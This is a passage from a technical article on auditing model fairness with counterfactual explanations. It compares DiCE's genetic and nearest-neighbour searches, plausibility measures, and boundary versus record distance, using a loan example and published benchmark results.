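| DiCE's KD-tree method | Nearby accepted records | Yes when retrieved, but not always after editing |
| NICE | The person's profile with some values from an accepted record | Usually not |
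| FACE | An accepted record at the end of a path of small steps | Yes |
| FACEGroup | A few accepted records for a whole group | Yes |

### How DiCE filters and edits what it retrieves

DiCE first retrieves a shortlist of the closest records, up to ten times as many as the user requested. It then reorders the shortlist using both distance and the number of features that differ from the person's, so a record slightly further away can rank higher if it changes fewer features. The function that users call has a setting for how much the number of changed features counts, but the published code doesn't pass the user's value to the search, so changing it has no effect.

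The search then works down the list and applies the user's restrictions, such as keeping race or marital status fixed. It can freeze a feature by discarding any real record that differs from the person on that feature, or by keeping the record and overwriting the feature with the person's own value. If applicant b's tenure is frozen, overwriting turns (51, 10) into (51, 2), a profile that nobody has and that the auditor must test on the model again. DiCE discards records that differ on a frozen feature, so freezing never creates an invented profile.

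After retrieving a record, DiCE can edit its numerical features. If a value is already close to the person's, the code moves it closer for as long as the model still accepts the profile. By default, "close" means within the 10th percentile of the feature's deviations from its median in the training data, and never more than the median absolute deviation. This step is meant to remove small differences that don't affect the decision, but the edited record may no longer match anyone.

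In the loan example, suppose the threshold for income is 6. Applicant a's neighbour (51, 10) is exactly 6 away in income, so the step lowers its income to 50, the lowest the model accepts. The result is (50, 10), which is not on file. Applicant b's neighbour (58, 2) is 13 away, so it does not change. The burden gap grows from 7 to 8 because the step shortens only distances that are already small. Members of a group with few close neighbours will benefit less often.

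DiCE stores the retrieved records and the edited profiles separately, but it displays and exports the edited ones by default. The tutorial states that the KD-tree's counterfactuals come only from the training data, but the tables below that statement show the edited versions, so some of the ages or working hours may not belong to the people retrieved. Cornacchia and colleagues also describe their KD-tree counterfactuals as members of the dataset, which is certain only if they used the unedited records. An auditor can get the real records by reading the `final_cfs_df` table or by setting `posthoc_sparsity_param` to `None`, which turns off the editing.

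### When the search runs out of records

Nearest-neighbour search can run out of profiles in its pool and return fewer counterfactuals than requested, whereas a genetic search can always try another combination of values. In the tutorial, the search first returns all four counterfactuals requested for the 27-year-old man, and all are married. When the user freezes marital status, race and gender, it returns only one, a 25-year-old with an associate degree and a job in sales. DiCE can print a message when it finds too few counterfactuals, but it doesn't in this run, so auditors should count the results themselves.

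In another run, the tutorial requests five counterfactuals aged between 30 and 50 who work between 40 and 60 hours a week. The search finds none for the same man, although the pool contains at least one record that qualifies. It belongs to the other person the tutorial examines, a 31-year-old self-employed man who works 60 hours a week and for whom the model predicts a high income. The search misses him because it applies the limits only after choosing a shortlist of 50 records. He is four years older than the first man and works 20 more hours a week, which makes him too distant to be on the shortlist. When the search reports "No counterfactuals found", the pool may therefore still contain some that a longer shortlist would include.

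The KD-tree also returned fewer counterfactuals than requested in the published audits. Cornacchia and colleagues requested 100 per person on the reduced Adult data and received a median of 77 for the neural network and 81 for the random forest.

The pool almost certainly contained more than 100 accepted records. About 24.8% of people in the data have a high income. In the test set, the neural network accepted 38% of these high-income people, and 75.4% of everyone it accepted had a high income. It therefore accepted about 12.5% of people, which would be around 5,700 of the 45,222 records. The same calculation gives about 6,400 for the random forest.

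Duplicates are a more likely explanation. The reduced data have only six features, and Cornacchia and colleagues also merged the types of employer into three classes, so many people have identical profiles. DiCE's code removes repeated profiles from the results. A request for 100 counterfactuals produces a shortlist of 1,000 records, and if each distinct profile appears 12 or 13 times on it, only about 80 remain. The search doesn't go back to the tree for more. An auditor could fix this by removing duplicates from the pool before building the tree, although the additional profiles would be further from the applicant.

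A shortfall can also distort the flip rate if the auditor divides by the number of counterfactuals requested instead of the number found. If the search finds 77 of the 100 counterfactuals requested for a person, and 60 of them fall in the other group, the flip rate is 60% instead of 78%. This would make a group look less affected just because the search found fewer records for its members.

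## Do the counterfactuals describe people who could exist?

A search that builds its own profiles can return one that no person could have. In *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues (2024) ran DiCE's methods on the Adult census data. One test case was a 41-year-old man whose marital status was "separated". They kept his marital status, sex, race and country fixed and requested five counterfactuals from each method. Four of the five profiles from the genetic method changed his household relationship to "husband", which contradicts his marital status. DiCE's random method changed it to "wife" in one profile. The nearest-neighbour method cannot produce this kind of contradiction when it returns unedited records, but it found no valid counterfactual for this man.

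Impossible profiles matter to an audit partly because they make the flip rate harder to interpret. The sensitive-feature classifier learned to predict group membership from real people, so it is unclear what its prediction for a separated husband means.

### Four measures of plausibility

The simplest measure is the distance from the counterfactual to the closest real record. MOC uses this as one of its four objectives. This distance would not reveal the problem with the separated husband, because a real married man could match him on every feature except marital status. With 12 features, that single mismatch gives a Gower distance of only about 0.08.

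The result also depends on which records the measure includes. In the loan example, the profile (50, 2) is 5 away from applicant b's record and 8 away from the nearest approved record. If the measure includes rejected people, a profile barely across the decision boundary can look plausible just because it is close to the applicant.

A single stray record can also make an otherwise empty region look plausible. Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024) point this out in *CountARFactuals* and show that MOC's default measure can favour profiles in a sparse gap between two crowded regions. Averaging the distance over several neighbours reduces the problem.

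The local outlier factor, or LOF, takes crowding into account. *ACE* (2025) gives the formula, which in words is:

LOF(c) = average, over the k records nearest to c, of (density around that record / density around c)

The density around a point is roughly the inverse of the average distance to its neighbours. An LOF near 1 means that the area around c is about as crowded as the areas around its neighbours, and a higher LOF means that c is more isolated. According to *ExDBSCAN* (2026), researchers usually treat points with an LOF above 1.5 as outliers. But *ACE* uses software that reverses the sign, so its threshold is −1.5, and *CONFEX* (2025) reports only +1 for plausible and −1 for implausible.

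Because LOF is relative, it can give a better score to a profile that is farther from the nearest real person. Suppose one group has incomes of 41, 42, 43, 44 and 45, and another has incomes of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. With k = 1, an invented income of 50 has an LOF of 5, because it is 5 away from a record whose own neighbour is only 1 away. An invented income of 110 has a better LOF of 1, because it is 10 away from a record whose own neighbour is also 10 away.

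A third approach estimates how common each combination of values is. Dandl, Blesch and colleagues use an adversarial random forest, which generates artificial records and trains a forest of decision trees to distinguish them from real ones. It then generates more realistic records and repeats the process until the forest can no longer tell the difference. The estimated density of a profile is:

density(c) = sum, over the leaves that contain c, of (weight of the leaf × density of each of c's values within the leaf, multiplied together)

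A leaf is an end point of a tree and contains similar records. Its weight is its share of the real records. To test this measure, the researchers created artificial datasets with 2 to 20 features and a known density. Across the counterfactuals from all the methods they tested, the median rank correlation with the true density was 0.84 for the forest and 0.69 for MOC's distance to the nearest record. Even a perfect density estimate measures only how common a profile is, so a density threshold might exclude a 70-year-old student, who is rare but possible.

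The fourth measure is connectedness. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path leads from it to a correctly classified training record without crossing the decision boundary. This measure is meant to separate decisions that rest on real cases from accidents of how the model fills in regions with no training data.

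In the loan example, (50, 2) is justified if the approved borrower at (58, 2) repaid the loan, because the model approves every income between 50 and 58. But (50, 200), with 200 years in the same job, is also justified, because connectedness doesn't limit how far a profile can be from real people.

### Accepted regions without real people

Laugel and colleagues first tested how often unjustified counterfactuals exist. For each person in a test set, they measured the distance to the nearest training record that the model correctly placed in the other class. They generated random profiles within that distance of the person and kept those that received the opposite prediction. They then linked profiles that were very close together and checked whether each linked cluster connected to a real record, extending the search beyond the original distance when necessary.

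Next, they ran three existing counterfactual generators on people for whom at least a quarter of these nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The table shows the results of both tests.

| Data and model | People with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | Unjustified results from the generators, for people at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 30–37% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 17–33% |
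| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 0–16% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 0–7% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 2–6% |

The recidivism data are the closest to what a fairness auditor would use. Most people in these data had an unjustified counterfactual nearby, yet the generators returned one for at most 6% of the people at high risk, and presumably for a lower proportion of everyone. The generators can therefore return unjustified counterfactuals, but far less often than the figure of 81% suggests. These results cover only HCLS, Growing Spheres and LORE, so the failure rates of CERTIFAI, GeCo and DiCE could be different.

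The problem also depends on the model. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals by design, because its accepted region is in one piece. An audit of such a model may still produce counterfactuals that are far from any real person.

An unjustified counterfactual is still a correct description of the model, which would accept that profile. Dandl, Blesch and colleagues question whether counterfactuals should always stay close to the data, since changing a decision sometimes requires extrapolation. An auditor looking for strange behaviour in a model might want to see unjustified counterfactuals, but they are less useful for estimating how the model treats its actual applicants.

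### Benchmarks of real and invented profiles

In *NICE*, Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021) compared ten methods on 40 datasets. They trained a neural network and a random forest on each dataset and explained 200 predictions from each model. For every prediction, they ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). They measured plausibility with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a profile and then reconstructs it. A larger reconstruction error suggests that the profile is less like those the autoencoder was trained on.

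They also checked whether each counterfactual still worked on the other model trained on the same data. The table shows selected results for the neural network.

| Method | Average plausibility rank | Average distance rank | Still valid on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, returning a real record | 3.10 | 5.10 | 94% |
| What-If Tool, returning a real record | 3.11 | 5.34 | 86% |
| NICE, optimised for plausibility | 3.27 | 3.48 | 81% |
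| NICE, optimised for distance | 4.15 | 1.72 | 69% |
| GeCo, genetic search | 6.09 | 7.95 | 48% |

Counterfactuals that were real records ranked well on plausibility and poorly on distance. GeCo ranked badly on both, but its ranks reflect both the quality of its profiles and its failures to find any. Brughmans and colleagues gave a method the worst rank whenever it returned nothing, and GeCo found a counterfactual in only about a third to a half of cases (the paper's text and tables give different figures). In its developers' own test on artificial classifiers, however, GeCo always found one.

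The last column is better evidence, because it appears to cover only the counterfactuals that each method found. By this measure, about half of GeCo's profiles relied on details of one model. That is a serious weakness in advice to an applicant, since the lender may replace its model, but it matters less in an audit of that model alone.

Conclusions about plausibility also depend more on the choice of measure than conclusions about distance do. Brughmans and colleagues found correlations between 0.45 and 0.75 among the rankings from four plausibility measures, while the correlations between their four distance measures were all above 0.9. Some plausibility measures automatically favour retrieved records, because a record in the data is at distance zero from itself.

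Yuan and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, since they ran the random, genetic and nearest-neighbour methods in DiCE on the same model. They measured plausibility by the average distance to the nearest record in the dataset:

| DiCE method | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.933 | 2.681 |
| Genetic | 8.031 | 13.429 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 8.000 | 13.000 |

The reported distances can't show which method produces more plausible profiles. By this measure, the random method's profiles were the most realistic, but the nearest-neighbour method returns real records, so its distance should be close to zero. The values of 8 and 13 match the numbers of categorical features in the two datasets, most likely because the categories were encoded differently in the counterfactuals and the data, so that every category counted as a mismatch.

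Yuan and colleagues also conclude that invented counterfactuals are valid more often than real ones. Their results do not support this for DiCE, because each of its three methods found a valid counterfactual for 76% of people in Adult and for everyone in German Credit. Only a fourth method, based on reinforcement learning, did better on Adult.

The published individual profiles are more informative. For a 36-year-old man in the Adult data who worked 70 hours a week, one counterfactual from DiCE's genetic search was a very unlikely person, a 17-year-old high-school graduate with a white-collar job, a 50-hour week and a capital loss of $2,258. Seventeen is the lowest age in the data, so this profile may come from DiCE's faulty mutation, which resets numbers to their minimum. Another genetic counterfactual, a 26-year-old with a bachelor's degree who worked 45 hours, was identical to one from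 the nearest-neighbour method, which takes its profiles straight from the data.

More recent work suggests that invented profiles do not necessarily score badly on plausibility. *ElliCE* (2026) tested its method with and without a requirement that counterfactuals come from the data. Without the requirement, the method could invent profiles, and their LOF scores were competitive with those of other methods that do not aim for plausibility. On a diabetes dataset, they were better than those of two such methods.

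### What plausibility costs in genetic search

Defenders of genetic search can reply that these faults are avoidable, because the search can treat plausibility as an objective or a constraint. Dandl, Blesch and colleagues made it an objective. They replaced MOC's distance to the nearest record with the forest's density estimate, and drew mutated values from the same forest. On their artificial datasets, this version produced more plausible profiles on average than ordinary MOC. More plausible profiles also tended to be further from the person and to change more features.

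The benchmark by Brughmans and colleagues shows the same trade-off. Optimising NICE for plausibility instead of distance improved its average plausibility rank from 4.15 to 3.27, but worsened its distance rank from 1.72 to 3.48. Their example from the Adult data is a 52-year-old divorced woman who worked 60 hours a week in sales. The version that minimised distance raised only her capital gains, from 0 to $5,178. The version that favoured plausibility also raised her age to 54, probably because people with gains of that size tend to be older. This version started from a real record with both changes and a 50-hour week.

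As in the loan example, favouring plausibility can raise one group's burden more than another's simply because fewer real people near the decision boundary resemble that group's members.

A constraint is stricter than an objective because it removes profiles from the search. *ACE* does this by giving an infinite penalty to every profile beyond its LOF threshold. Schleich and colleagues built feature groups into GeCo, and grouping marital status with household relationship would have ruled out the separated husband. But the analyst has to anticipate each problem, and every additional group makes the search more like retrieval. If all features were in one group, the search could return only whole existing records.

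Strict constraints can also leave a person with no counterfactual, as happened to the 41-year-old man in the nearest-neighbour search. An auditor who averages distances over everyone else leaves out some of the hardest cases. If such cases are more common in one group, that group's burden will look too low.

### A real record is another person

Brughmans and colleagues call a retrieved record plausible by definition, since it describes someone who exists. This assumes that the data are correct and no later step has edited the record. But the person it describes may have little in common with the applicant.

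*Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) illustrates this with data on drinking and driving. An 80-kilogram man who has had six units of alcohol in an hour on an empty stomach is over the limit. A useful counterfactual is the same man after an hour and a half. Another record under the limit belongs to a woman of the same weight who had a full meal and drank 6.5 units over three hours. She is just as real, but he can't tell from her record which of the four differences matters.

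Keane and Smyth call a counterfactual good if it differs from the person in at most two features, a limit they base on psychological research into how people learn categories. They compared pairs of records from different classes in 20 well-known datasets, and in nearly all of them fewer than 1% of pairs met this standard. In German Credit, 99.9% of about 177,000 pairs differed in at least five features.

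These percentages make the problem look worse than it is, for two reasons. The comparison required exact matches, so incomes of 50,000 and 50,001 counted as different. A search also needs only one good record per person. If there are 500 accepted records and 1% of pairs are good, an applicant has five good records on average.

The proportion of people with at least one good counterfactual is therefore more relevant. Keane and Smyth found that it averaged only about 11% across five datasets, even when they treated numbers within 1–2% of each other as equal. They raised it to just over 40% by finding a similar case that had a good counterfactual and copying that counterfactual's changed values into the person's profile. Trying further values from other real records raised it to almost 94%. Although Keane and Smyth advocate using real cases, they had to create new profiles to cover most people.

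Counterfactuals taken from real records can also require changes that nobody could make. In the German Credit data, Yuan and colleagues examined an unemployed 55-year-old who wanted to borrow 9,283 marks over 42 months. The nearest-neighbour method returned five people aged 29 to 38, who differed from the applicant in 7 to 11 of the 20 features. One was a 30-year-old who had been in the same job for at least seven years. The genetic method's profiles were also younger than the applicant, at 19 to 34, although they differed in only 7 or 8 features.

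Restrictions on age can remove such results, but they can't guarantee that the remaining changes are possible. A record describes another person's current situation, not how the applicant could reach it. Dandl, Blesch and colleagues warn that even plausible counterfactuals are not, in general, recommendations, because advice requires knowledge of causes. For example, if a model accepts people with larger savings, an applicant who borrows money to increase their savings balance might be accepted but be no more able to repay.

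An impossible change can still be informative when an audit examines only the model's behaviour. But the number of differing features matters there too, because a comparison across 11 features reveals little about which ones affected the decision.

### Plausible for which group?

All of these measures can use the whole dataset, and larger groups then have more influence on what counts as plausible. Suppose 90% of the records belong to group A and 10% to group B. Profile p is common in A and rare in B, and profile q is the reverse:

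| Profile | Density within A | Density within B | Density in the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.9 × 0.100 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0901 |
| q | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.100 = 0.0109 |

Under the whole-dataset measure, p is about eight times as plausible as q, even for a member of group B. A genetic search that optimises for plausibility therefore tends to move B's counterfactuals towards profiles typical of A. This can increase both B's burden and its flip rate, even if the model treats p and q identically. Nearest-neighbour search doesn't calculate a density, but a reference pool with few accepted members of B can have a similar effect.

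*CEL* (2026), a benchmark of counterfactual methods, found a related problem with methods that recommend one change to a whole subgroup. The change may suit people near the subgroup's centre, but it moves those at the edge into regions with fewer real people.

One remedy is to measure plausibility within the applicant's own group. The adversarial random forest can do this because it can estimate density conditional on a fixed feature such as sex. The auditor would need to know each person's group, or estimate it and accept some errors. A small group also provides fewer records for estimating density.

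Using only the applicant's group has a disadvantage too. If few women in the data have long careers because employers used to exclude them, a search restricted to profiles typical of women will seldom show that the model rewards long careers. An auditor can measure how common each counterfactual is both in the whole dataset and among women. If it is common in the whole dataset but rare among women, the applicant would need a profile that few women in the data have to be accepted in this way.

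## Which parts of the decision boundary does each search reach?

Genetic search can approach the decision boundary from almost any direction. Nearest-neighbour search returns the closest accepted record, which may lie well beyond the boundary. The two searches can therefore give different distances for the same person even when both work perfectly.

### Distance to the boundary and distance to the data

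For a rejected person x, an auditor could measure either of two distances:

boundary distance(x) = smallest d(x, c) over all possible profiles c that the model accepts

record distance(x) = smallest d(x, r) over all records r in the reference pool that the model accepts

*Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2023) defines boundary distance in essentially this way. For a given person, boundary distance depends only on the model and the distance measure, while record distance also depends on who is in the pool. Every record is a possible profile, so record distance is never smaller than boundary distance.

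There is also a limit on how much larger it can be. Let c be the closest possible counterfactual, and let s be the distance from c to the nearest accepted record. Going from x to that record through c covers the boundary distance plus s, and the direct route is no longer than that. So:

boundary distance ≤ record distance ≤ boundary distance + s

In the loan example, where the model approves any income of at least 50, both applicants reach the upper limit:

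| | Applicant a (45, 10) | Applicant b (45, 2) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| From the closest counterfactual to the nearest approved record (s) | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Record distance | 6 | 13 | 7 |

A thorough genetic search correctly finds no gap. Nearest-neighbour search finds a gap of 7, but only because the lender's file has no approved member of group B with an income near 50. One more approved record at (51, 2) would reduce b's record distance to 6 and close the gap without changing the model.

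Researchers have used boundary distance to study fairness without generating counterfactuals. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) compares the proportion of each group that lies further than a given distance from the boundary. In that work, being close to the boundary is a disadvantage because a small disturbance can change the person's classification, whereas for a rejected applicant being close is an advantage.

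Boundary distance is hard to calculate exactly for complex models. *FaiR-N* (2020), a method for training fairer neural networks, approximates it by treating the network as linear near the boundary. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) studies models that give each profile the majority label of its k closest training records. It proves that deciding whether a profile has a counterfactual within a given distance under such a model is NP-complete when distance is the sum of absolute differences, as in the loan example. No known algorithm solves every case quickly. A genetic search can therefore also overstate boundary distance, but its error depends on how well it searches rather than on how many records lie nearby.

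### How the excess depends on records and features

The excess is the record distance minus the boundary distance, and it can be no larger than s. How large s tends to be depends on how densely the accepted records are packed. Bhattacharyya, Chakrabarti and Chakraborti (2018), in *The average distance of the n-th neighbour in a uniform distribution*, give a formula for points scattered evenly through a space of volume 1. With n points in d dimensions, the average distance to the nearest one is:

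average nearest distance = C × n^(−1/d)

C depends only on d, and is about 0.5 for two dimensions, 0.71 for six and 0.94 for 12. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, the formula gives these distances:

| Features | 100 records | 1,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

With two features, halving the distance takes four times as many records. With six it takes 64 times as many, and with 12 it takes 4,096 times as many. A lender with many features can't realistically collect enough data to remove the excess.

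The table also shows that a difference in the density of accepted records can create a false gap between groups. Suppose there are 10,000 accepted records in the region around group A's rejected members, and 1,000 in a region of the same size around group B's. The average of s is then higher for group B by about 0.01 with two features, 0.07 with six and 0.09 with 12, even if the boundary is equally close to both groups.

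These figures are only a rough guide. The formula ignores the edges of the space. A counterfactual on the boundary also has accepted records on only one side, so the nearest accepted record is somewhat further away. Real data are unevenly distributed and often include categorical features. However, *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates* (2026) notes that d is the local dimension of the data. This can be lower than the number of features because a column that can be calculated exactly from the others adds no dimension.

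The excess can also be well below s. Suppose we use straight-line distance, the boundary is 3 away, and the nearest accepted record is on the boundary, 4 to the side. The record is then 5 away, so the excess is 2, although s is 4.

Leofante and Potyka's experiments give some idea of how much further away real records are than the decision boundary. They chose up to five accepted records per person, in different directions, and repeatedly halved the line between the person and each record to find where the model's decision changed. On average, the real records were 22% further away than these boundary points in a diabetes dataset, 40% further in one called no2 and 31% further in one on the popularity of news articles. The gap to the nearest part of the boundary is probably larger than these percentages, because that part may be in another direction.

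### When thin data look like a harsh model

Nearest-neighbour search uses the model only to decide which records belong in the pool. If two models accept the same records, the search returns the same counterfactuals for anyone both models reject, even if their boundaries differ between the records. Its results therefore don't distinguish a harsh model from a lenient one that has few accepted records near its boundary. Cavus and Yardimci suspect that this kind of data scarcity widened the gaps they found with nearest-neighbour search.

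The boundary can move considerably without much effect on a model's accuracy. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) retrained only the last layer of image and text classifiers, starting from different random values. Accuracy changed little, but the share of searches within a fixed distance that could change the prediction varied substantially. They also found that boundary distance predicted the search's results better when combined with the distance to the 20th-nearest example of the other class. The two distances clearly carried different information, although none of these models were tabular.

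A gap caused by thin data can be real, because models learn their boundaries from data. Suppose the lender replaced its income rule with a model that copies the decision of the closest record on file. The boundary would then lie halfway between each applicant and the nearest approved record, so a's boundary distance would be 3 and b's 6.5. The shortage of approved records in group B would have made the model itself less favourable to b. A thorough genetic search would find this gap of 3.5, while nearest-neighbour search would still report 7.

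### When an empty region looks like a favour

Suppose we add a flaw to the original income rule, so that the model also approves anyone with a tenure of 0 and an income of at least 44. Nobody on file has a tenure of 0. Applicant b can now reach (45, 0) at a distance of 2. That profile is 10 away from applicant a, whose closest counterfactual is still (50, 10), at a distance of 5. An audit by genetic search would therefore report that the model favours group B by 3. Nearest-neighbour search misses the flaw and still reports 6 and 13.

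A flaw like this can also hide real disadvantage. Suppose the model is stricter with people who have a short tenure, and requires an income of 53 from anyone with less than five years in the job. Applicant b's boundary distance is then 8, which is 3 more than a's. The table shows how two versions of the flaw change this result:

| What the model approves | Boundary distance: a | Boundary distance: b | Record distance: a | Record distance: b |
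|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least 50 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| The same, or tenure 0 with income of at least 44 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| Income of at least 50, or 53 if tenure is under 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| The stricter rule, or tenure 0 with income of at least 48 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| The stricter rule, or tenure 0 with income of at least 44 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 13 |

The flaw hides b's disadvantage in the fourth row and reverses it in the last. Nearest-neighbour search gives the same result for all five models. That result happens to point in the right direction for the stricter rule, but it would point the same way for the neutral rule.

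Whether a genetic search can find the flaw depends on which feature values it is allowed to try. CERTIFAI can find it if the auditor permits a tenure of 0. GeCo can't, because it uses only values on file. According to *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), MOC keeps each feature between its lowest and highest observed values. Observed tenures here run from 2 to 10, so MOC can't try 0 either, but it can search regions within that range that contain no records. If the flaw applied to a tenure of 4 instead of 0, MOC could find (45, 4), which is also 2 away from b.

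Sometimes the auditor wants to find such regions. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019), which introduced DiCE, points out that odd edge cases can help developers debug a model and fairness evaluators discover bias. In this example, an applicant who learned of the flaw could change jobs just before applying. The region may also be empty only because the lender used to turn away people who had just started a job. If the lender changes that policy, real applicants will soon have these profiles, and the flaw will affect decisions about them.

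An auditor who wants to know how the model treats its present applicants should instead check how many accepted records lie near each counterfactual. Gemou and colleagues similarly distinguish supported changes of prediction, which end with enough examples of the new class nearby, from unsupported ones. Reporting the burden with and without the unsupported counterfactuals would show how much of a gap in burden between groups depends on empty regions.

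### How much of the boundary do k counterfactuals cover?

The closest counterfactual gives only one point on the boundary and the direction the boundary faces there. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that the straight line from a person to their closest counterfactual meets a smooth boundary at a right angle. Each such pair therefore determines a flat surface that touches the boundary at that point. If the accepted region has no dents or holes, n of these surfaces from randomly chosen people enclose it, with an error that shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)), where d is the number of features. Halving the error takes about six times as many counterfactuals with six features and 45 times as many with 12. A retrieved record shows only that the boundary lies somewhere between the person and the record.

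That result concerns one counterfactual for each of many people. Several counterfactuals for the same person may all lie close together. A genetic search can also get stuck at a local optimum, a profile that no small change improves although a better one exists. In the original model with the flaw at tenure 0, (50, 2) is a local optimum for applicant b. Changing only the tenure to 0 gives (50, 0), which is accepted but is 7 away from b, whereas (50, 2) is 5 away. The search may discard (50, 0) before another mutation lowers its income to 45.

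Even an exact search can give similar people very different answers. With the same flawed model, an applicant with an income of 45 and a tenure of 4 gets the counterfactual (45, 0), while one with the same income and a tenure of 6 gets (50, 6). Leofante and Potyka show that no method that returns only the closest counterfactual can avoid such jumps when a person is between two parts of the boundary. They recommend returning several counterfactuals, but infinitely many may be almost as close as the closest one, most of them near copies.

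MOC can return near copies of the same counterfactual. In *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes a software package containing MOC, the search returned 82 profiles for one applicant in the German Credit data, of which 40 reached the required score. The first three changed only the size of the loan, lowering it from 12,680 to 7,460, 7,054 and 6,435. If an auditor counted these three separately in a flip rate, reducing the loan would have three times the weight of a way to approval with only one counterfactual.

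Restarting a search from different random points doesn't reliably solve this problem. Mothilal and colleagues tried it with a gradient-based search on COMPAS, a reoffending dataset with only one numerical feature. When they requested ten counterfactuals per person, most were duplicates or invalid.

A search can instead aim for diversity directly. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes two common approaches. One divides the feature space into parts and searches each one, and the other maximises the distances between the counterfactuals. Leofante and Potyka use a third approach, which keeps a record only if its direction from the person differs enough from the directions of those already chosen. Counterfactuals that are far apart can't all be in the closest part of the boundary, so an average over a diverse set tends to overstate the boundary distance. Burden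 should therefore use only the closest counterfactual.

Mothilal and colleagues also tested how well a few counterfactuals describe the nearby boundary. They built a classifier that labels a profile by whether it is closer to the original person or to one of the counterfactuals, and compared its labels with the model's on 1,000 random profiles around the person. With four diverse counterfactuals on Adult, the F1 score (1 is perfect agreement) was only 0.44 at the shortest range they tested. Diverse sets generally scored about the same as sets from methods without a diversity term. Diversity made it easier to find many distinct counterfactuals, but there is little evidence here that it described the boundary better.

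A genetic search can fit 100 counterfactuals into a small area near the closest one, but nearest-neighbour search soon uses up the closest records and has to look further away for more. By Bhattacharyya and colleagues' formula, the 100th-nearest record is on average about 11 times as far away as the nearest with two features, 2.3 times with six and 1.5 times with 12. The ratio is smaller with more features partly because even the nearest record is distant.

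A larger k can therefore change the result of an audit. In the loan example with k = 2, each applicant gets both approved records. The average distance is then 13.5 for both applicants, so the gap of 7 disappears.

At the largest possible k, which is the number of accepted records, the search returns all of them for every applicant. If 70% of those records belong to men and the sensitive-feature classifier is always right, the flip rate is 70% for women and 30% for men. This 40-point gap depends only on who is in the pool of accepted records, so it would be the same wherever the boundary lay between the accepted and rejected records.

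## Do the two searches give the same verdict on the same model?

On ordinary models, genetic and nearest-neighbour search usually agree about which group is worse off. On models trained to reduce bias, their results often differ, and in one case they find opposite groups worse off. Nearly all of this evidence comes from two teams. Cornacchia and colleagues compared flip rates, while Cavus and Yardimci compared burden and two related measures.

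### Flip rates for ten models

For *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, Cornacchia and colleagues audited ten models with DiCE's genetic and nearest-neighbour methods, requesting 100 counterfactuals for each rejected person. Seven of the models are ordinary classifiers. The other three use the protected attribute during training to reduce bias, but don't need it to make a decision:

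- Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second network, which tries to guess the protected attribute from the model's output.
- LFERM (linear fair empirical risk minimisation) constrains a support vector machine to accept qualified members of both groups at similar rates.
- FairC (fair classification) limits how strongly the model's scores can correlate with the protected attribute.

The team used the full Adult data, the reduced version with six features, German Credit, and Crime. In Crime, each record is a US community, the favourable prediction is a below-median level of violent crime, and the groups are "white" and "other".

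The table shows the gap in flip rates between women and men, in percentage points. A positive number means women's counterfactuals flipped more often. The published gaps have no signs, so the signs here come from the group rates in the same paper.

| Audited model | Adult, genetic | Adult, nearest-neighbour | Reduced Adult, genetic | Reduced Adult, nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 67.1 | 76.0 | 40.0 | −8.4 |
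| Decision tree | 70.2 | 77.1 | 39.7 | 12.7 |
| Support vector machine | 74.0 | 79.4 | 18.3 | −11.7 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 70.9 | 78.4 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.4 | 78.4 | 69.0 | 59.2 |
| Random forest | 73.1 | 76.7 | 71.1 | 83.9 |
| Neural network | 71.3 | 78.0 | 92.4 | 89.4 |
| LFERM | 32.4 | 68.3 | 39.7 | 60.6 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 8.0 | 53.9 | 33.2 | 85.8 |
| FairC | −38.7 | 36.3 | 80.1 | 72.2 |

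On the full Adult data, the two searches are within 9 points of each other for every ordinary model. On Crime, they are within 9 points for all ten models, including the debiased ones. When marital status is the protected attribute on Adult, the searches differ by less than 7 points for each ordinary model, but the gap for FairC is 39 points with genetic search and 97 with nearest-neighbour search.

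The two searches agree much less on the reduced data, even for some ordinary models. For logistic regression, genetic search gives a gap of 40 points against women, while nearest-neighbour search gives a small gap against men.

An auditor choosing the fairest model would also get different answers from the two searches. On Adult, adversarial debiasing has the smallest gap under genetic search, while FairC has the smallest under nearest-neighbour search. On reduced Adult, adversarial debiasing has the second-smallest gap of the ten models under one search and the second-largest under the other. The rank correlation between the two searches, with models ranked by the size of their gaps, is 0.92 on Crime, 0.79 on Adult, 0.50 on reduced Adult and about zero on German Credit. Some of this disagreement is noise, since six of the ordinary models on Adult are within 4 points of each other under genetic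 search and their order means little.

### Why debiased models divide the searches

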